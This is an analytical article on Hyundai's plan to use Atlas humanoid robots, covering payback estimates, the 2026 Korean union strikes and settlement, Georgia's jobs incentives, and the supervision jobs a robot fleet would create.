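Chinese humanoids are far cheaper than Atlas. The Star lists Unitree's latest model at $4,900 and a scaled-down AgiBot robot at about $14,000. But Yoo Jiwoong, an analyst at Daol Investment & Securities, says Atlas can lift 50 kilograms, compared with 20 for Tesla's Optimus and Figure AI's robots and less for Chinese ones. He argues that this makes Atlas the only humanoid suitable for every manufacturing site. His argument is fair for heavy boxes, but Atlas can lift 50 kilograms only briefly, and many car parts weigh much less.

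A cheaper robot could earn back its price sooner than Atlas and still save less money overall. Suppose a $14,000 robot did 25 percent of a worker's output over two shifts and cost as much as Atlas to run. It would earn back its price in about ten months, but over five years it would save only $73,500 after its purchase price, compared with $220,000 for Atlas at 60 percent output. If the cheaper robot also reached 60 percent, it would save $336,000, and the Group would have little reason to prefer Atlas for light work except that it owns Atlas's maker.

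Tesla may also have a cost advantage. Analysts at DS Investment & Securities told Bloomberg that Tesla develops more of its robot itself, while the Group has to pay Nvidia and outside AI developers. They still expect demand to be large enough for a second big supplier. That demand could help Boston Dynamics sell robots, but it would not make Atlas cheaper for Hyundai and Kia.

Another objection is that wheeled robots or fixed arms could do much of the work for less. Kyobo Research Center gives the usual reply, that humanoids need no new infrastructure. The savings depend on the factory. At the Metaplant, where driverless vehicles already move most of the materials, rearranging a work area for a simpler robot may be fairly cheap.

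Boston Dynamics presents the ability to copy skills across a fleet as an advantage of Atlas, and copying them would also spread the cost of training. If teaching a job cost $500,000, that would add $50,000 per robot in a fleet of ten, but only $1,000 per robot in a fleet of 500. Fixed arms can share software too, but they are less likely to do the same job in the same layout at many plants.

Tariffs could make imported parts more expensive, and the Group's suppliers are largely South Korean. Its investor slides list a local supply chain among the advantages of the United States, and the planned actuator factory would avoid import duties on the most expensive parts. However, making parts in the United States could cost more than making them in South Korea, which would cancel some of the savings from avoiding tariffs. Tariffs are a fairly small risk to the payback period. A 25 percent tariff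 on all $74,850 of parts would add about $18,700 to the cost of a robot, or a little over three months to the payback period in the main example.

Doubts about output are much more serious. Notebookcheck reports that analysts consider $130,000 too high a price for replacing a skilled worker, because humanoids still have trouble with balance, overheating joints and handling objects precisely. Analysts at KB Securities are more confident. After Boston Dynamics released a video in February of Atlas recovering from a failed jump, they said the robot could go to industrial sites without separate training there. But the Group opened its training centre at the Metaplant seven months later, which suggests that the robots do need such training.

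Playter told George that most rivals were still giving demonstrations while Boston Dynamics had a path to making money. The company has paying customers for Spot and Stretch, but it has not published how much work Atlas can do in a shift. The closest comparison is Figure 02, which averaged about 56 percent of the required pace at BMW, including any time spent waiting for the line. At $130,000, Atlas would pay for itself in just over two years if it produced the same share of a worker's output over two shifts.

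## What the plan means for factory workers

Atlas will pay for itself mainly by doing work that people do now, so Hyundai's workers have a direct interest in where the company uses it. The strongest opposition has come from South Korea, even though the robots are due to start work in Georgia. As of July 2026, Hyundai had not decided whether to use humanoids in its Korean plants, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026).

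### Why the dispute began in South Korea

Hyundai Motor Company's Korean union regularly negotiates over factory changes as well as pay. In June 2026, it agreed to let the company demolish and rebuild Plant 1 and another production line at Ulsan, the company's main manufacturing site. The union and the company reached this agreement in their Employment Stability Committee, 헤럴드경제 reports, but left compensation during the shutdown and the choice of car models for later talks. In 2023, they signed an agreement on new businesses, partly because the switch to electric cars reduces the number of workers needed to make engines and transmissions. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Special Agreement for Future Co-Growth* describes one result, a plan for a new Korean plant to build limited-edition cars.

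The union had a reason to object early and a forum in which to do so. Hyundai Motor Group had said in January that it wanted to use Atlas across its production sites, so Korean workers could expect the robots at their own plants if the Georgia trial went well.

On 22 January, Hyundai Motor's Korean union warned members in a letter that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It predicted "employment shocks", according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). Hyundai replied that robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, The Korea Times reported.

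In the letter, the union also objected to the Metaplant itself, which it said was already threatening jobs at two Korean factories. People in Ulsan can lose work if Hyundai moves production of a car from there to Georgia, and a veto over robots in South Korea would not prevent that.

### What the union asked for

The union put AI on the agenda of its annual wage talks, which began on 6 May. It demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). It also wanted the company to consult it before introducing AI or robots.

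헤럴드경제's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks* reports that the company replied at the eighth round of talks that South Korea's data-protection and AI laws already gave workers enough protection, and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment. The first argument is weak because those laws deal with how companies handle personal data and AI systems, and don't guarantee anyone a job. The second is more reasonable, since nobody knows how much work Atlas can do in a shift. But that uncertainty is also a reason for the union to seek protection before the robots arrive, while it has the most bargaining power.

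The union also wanted fixed monthly salaries. Hyundai has paid its production workers by the hour for nearly 60 years, with extra for overtime, nights and special shifts. If robots took over some of those hours, workers could keep their jobs and still earn less. A fixed salary would protect their income, but it wouldn't protect the number of jobs.

Most of the other demands were routine. They included a rise of 149,600 won (about $110) in monthly base pay, 30 percent of the previous year's net profit as performance pay, a larger regular bonus, a later retirement age and the return of dismissed workers.

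### The strikes

On 24 June, more than 86 percent of the union's members voted to allow a strike. Before the strike began, the union and the company made some progress on new technology. On 6 July, 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that they were close to a special agreement covering the introduction of AI, and on 8 July they agreed to commission a joint study of fixed salaries.

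The first partial strike came on 13 July. *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026) lists nine days of stoppages that month. Each shift stopped for two hours a day on the first three days and four hours a day on the other six, for a total of 30 hours. The strikes resumed after the summer holiday, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then it had struck 15 times, for 60 hours per worker. The plants run two shifts and both stopped, so the production lines lost 120 hours.

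*Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) calls the July strike at Hyundai the first in the world's car industry over humanoids. This overstates the role of robots, because the article leaves out the pay dispute. It also gives the starting date as 15 July, which is two days late. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists the main disagreements as pay and performance bonuses, dismissed workers, the retirement age and the regular bonus, but not robots. However, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) names new technology as one of the key issues that delayed a deal. Robots made the talks harder, but the union would probably have had enough reasons to strike without them.

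### How much the strikes cost

Estimates of the number of cars lost are close together, but estimates of lost sales are not.

| Source | Cars lost | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate in several reports | 55,200 | More than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) |
| Financial News | 54,000 | 20.128 billion won |
| Lee | Not given | More than 1 trillion won |

The car totals in the first two rows differ because they are based on slightly different production rates. Over 120 hours, 55,200 cars works out to 460 an hour and 54,000 to 450.

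The won figure in Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) is almost certainly a translation error, because it would mean each car sold for about 373,000 won ($270). If the original figure was 2.0128 trillion won, the average would be about 37 million won per car, which is believable and fairly close to the 42 million implied by the industry estimate.

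Lee's figure of "more than 1 trillion" won is harder to explain. At 42 million won per car, 1 trillion won is only about 24,000 cars, so the estimate may date from earlier in the strikes. It may also be a cautious minimum, which would be consistent with 2.3 trillion won.

These figures don't measure Hyundai's lost profit, because the company saved some costs while the lines were stopped, including the strikers' wages, and it can recover some sales by building the delayed cars later. But the 60 hours of strikes were expensive enough to show that the union could make it costly for Hyundai to introduce robots over its objections.

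### What the settlement says about robots

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. Members approved it on 31 August, with 19,183 votes in favour and 11,914 against. The yes votes came from 61.55 percent of those who voted, but 48.4 percent of all members, because 8,472 people did not vote.

The union had 39,638 members at the time. The Korea Times reported 400,000, which must be a mistake for 40,000, since the whole Group employs only about 250,000 people worldwide.

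The table compares the main demands with the result.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI | Job guarantees and compulsory consultation in advance | Information about new projects, talks about employment and a joint response to change |
| Fixed monthly salaries | Their introduction | Discussion over the medium to long term |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
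| Performance pay | 30 percent of net profit | 400 percent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | An increase | New talks in 2027 |
| Retirement at 60 | A later age | A later age if the law changes |

Hyundai and its union accepted that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. Hyundai promised to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes", and the two sides agreed to respond together to changes in the industry. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that they would also discuss employment when the company introduced new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026).

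The reported terms include no veto, no limit on the number of robots and no guarantee that a worker whose task goes to Atlas will keep a job. They require discussion of employment, but not agreement. As Reuters described it, the promise to discuss employment applies to new businesses, so it might not cover putting Atlas on an existing assembly line, which could count as a new technology but not a new business.

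The union did not get the rule it announced in January, but it may still be able to delay robots. It kept its place on the Employment Stability Committee, where it had just negotiated the rebuilding at Ulsan. A plan to put Atlas on a Korean line would probably go to that committee too, and if talks there failed, the union could make robots an issue in its next wage negotiations. The settlement gives the union no influence over the Metaplant, so the strikes do not directly affect the 2028 start.

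Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers in South Korea, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the settlement as a trade between the pace of change in the factories and job security. The hiring is a concession, but a small one, equal to 1.3 percent of the union's membership. If members' ages were spread evenly over 35-year careers, about 1,100 would retire each year, so the 500 recruits would replace fewer than half of one year's retirees.

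Hyundai could also introduce robots without dismissing anyone by leaving some jobs empty when workers retire, so a guarantee for current employees would not stop the workforce from shrinking. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) reports that Hyundai had already lost nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade. The site is strongly hostile to both the company and the union's leaders, so its figure needs confirmation, but it is right that the promised hiring has yet to happen.

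### Kia's union and subcontracted workers

Kia has its own union, which raised the issue before the Georgia announcement. In September 2025, it asked for a special committee on AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Calls for "AI Committee"*. Kia's management preferred to use the existing Employment Stability Committee, where the two sides already discussed how much each plant and line would produce.

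In 2026, the Kia union mainly wanted the same rise in base pay as Hyundai's union, 30 percent of operating profit as performance pay, a working week of four and a half days and later retirement. It announced partial strikes for 26 to 28 August, but reached a tentative deal on 25 August, a few hours after Hyundai's union did. Members were due to vote on 28 August. The deal must have passed by early September, because Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Wage Settlement* (2026) describes Hyundai as the last of South Korea's five big carmakers to settle.

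Kia and its union also signed a separate agreement on safety and job security. They will respond together to changes in the industry and try to turn greater competitiveness into secure employment, as 홍 (2026) reports in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*. This is even less specific than Hyundai's promise to share information. Because it commits Kia only to an effort, the company could cut jobs and still argue that it had tried.

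The workers most exposed to Atlas may not belong to either bargaining group. At Hyundai's Korean factories, subcontractors' employees have long done some of the parts sequencing, which is the first job planned for Atlas. Hyundai's union asked the company to negotiate over the rights of indirectly employed workers, but at the eighth round of talks the company replied that those workers were not a party to the negotiations.

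A new South Korean law, the Yellow Envelope Act, could change that by requiring a company to bargain with subcontractors' employees if it effectively controls their working conditions. In June, a regional labour commission in Ulsan was considering whether Hyundai had that control. If subcontracted workers win the right to bargain with Hyundai, the company will have to negotiate with them before it automates their jobs. Otherwise, it could end or reduce a subcontractor's contract without replacing any of its own staff.

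### What say workers have in Georgia

No union has bargaining rights at the Metaplant, so Hyundai has no legal duty to negotiate with employees before it brings in robots. That would change if they voted to join the United Auto Workers, the main American car workers' union, which launched a campaign in 2023 to organise Hyundai and other non-union carmakers.

Federal law protects employees who act together to improve their conditions, whether or not they have a union. Workers can also report a dangerous robot to OSHA, but the agency has no power over whether a robot replaces a worker. Large employers must normally give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but that rule wouldn't apply if the Metaplant used Atlas to avoid hiring people.

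In the first few years, a few dozen robots would probably reduce future hiring rather than cause layoffs, because the plant is adding shifts and needs many more workers. The people affected would be applicants who never got an offer, and even a strong union has difficulty representing them.

### Jobs promised to the state

Georgia has more influence than the workers because it helped pay for the factory. In 2022, the state and local governments agreed to give the Group $1.8 billion in tax breaks and other incentives. In return, the Group promised to invest $5.5 billion and create 8,100 jobs with average pay of $58,105. Plans for a battery factory on the same site later raised the incentives to about $2.1 billion and the job target to 8,500 by 2031.

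The earlier payback calculation also uses the $58,105 wage. That figure appears in the 2022 agreement, so it may be what Hyundai promised to pay rather than what production workers earn.

The car plant had more than 1,700 workers in May 2026 and expected to pass 2,000 by the end of the year, a little under a quarter of the 8,500-job target. Jobs at the battery factory also count, so the site is closer to the target than this suggests, but it still has a lot of hiring to do in five years.

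Robots do not count towards Hyundai's jobs target, which covers only people. Buying them could help the Group meet its investment promise, since they are factory equipment, but might make the jobs target harder to reach. The state can recover some of its incentives if the company falls short.

The tax credits give the Group a small reason to prefer people to robots. The 2022 package included about $212 million in credits, with each new job worth $5,250 a year for five years. In the main example from the payback calculation, an Atlas working two shifts at 60 percent of a person's output replaces 1.2 workers, so the Group would lose $6,300 a year in credits for each robot. But the robot would do $90,000 worth of work a year, so the credits alone are unlikely to change the Group's decision.

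A stricter agreement could count only jobs that last beyond 2031, or reduce the incentives when automation replaces people. Georgia signed its agreement more than three years before the Group announced its plan for Atlas, and the state has less bargaining power now that the factory is open.

The state also pays to train new employees through its Quick Start programme, at no cost to the company. Metaplant trainees already learn manual jobs, such as fitting wiring harnesses, and get used to working near Spot. Quick Start could add courses on restarting Atlas or replacing its limbs. These courses would help some people move to better jobs, but taxpayers would be paying to train people to maintain a robot that reduces the number of jobs taxpayers were promised.

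### How many people a fleet of robots needs

In the January announcement published by Boston Dynamics (2026), the Group describes its robots as "created to assist and collaborate with individuals". It expects people to do less physical work and spend more time training and supervising robots. Such jobs will exist. Some Metaplant employees already supervise machines from tablets, and Boston Dynamics has been hiring for a second shift of its data team. The difficulty is how many of these jobs there will be.

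Suppose the Metaplant had 100 Atlas robots, each working two shifts at 60 percent of a person's output. Together they would do the work of 120 people. The table shows how many supervisors they would need and how that would affect the payback period. It uses the earlier price of $130,000 per robot and labour cost of $75,000 per worker, and keeps other running costs at $12,200 per robot a year.

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisors over two shifts | Fall in the number of jobs | Payback period |
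|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | About 10 | 110 | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 46 years |

The first row uses the earlier assumption that each robot needs 25 minutes of help per shift. Supervision would then create only about one job for every 12 that the robots took over. If each person supervised two robots, most of the jobs would remain in a different form, but Hyundai would have almost no financial reason to buy Atlas.

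Hyundai can't recover its investment in Atlas quickly if supervising the robots creates nearly as many jobs as they replace. A large number of supervisors would mean that the robots still needed a lot of help. As the robots became more reliable, each supervisor could look after more of them, so the supervising jobs would also be among the first to disappear.

Maintaining the robots would create some more jobs. If one technician could maintain 25 robots, the fleet of 100 would need eight technicians over two shifts. With the ten supervisors in the first row, that makes 18 jobs, or 15 percent of the 120 jobs the robots would do. At the same rates, 25,000 robots would do the work of 30,000 people and create about 4,600 jobs, assuming Hyundai and Kia had enough work for the robots.

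Training is even less likely to employ many people. Demonstrating 1,000 parts separately would take about 833 hours on one robot, less than half a working year for one operator. Even if preparation and failed attempts made the work take ten times as long, four or five people could do it in a year. New car models would add work, but because the robots can share skills, the number of trainers would depend mainly on how many tasks Atlas had to learn, not on how many robots were in use.

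The claim is more convincing early on, while the fleet is small, the robots need frequent help, and the Metaplant is still hiring. A parts picker there could learn to supervise the robots that took over the picking, and might prefer that to lifting suspension struts all day. That switch would be harder for a worker in Ulsan, because most of the training jobs so far are with Boston Dynamics in the United States.
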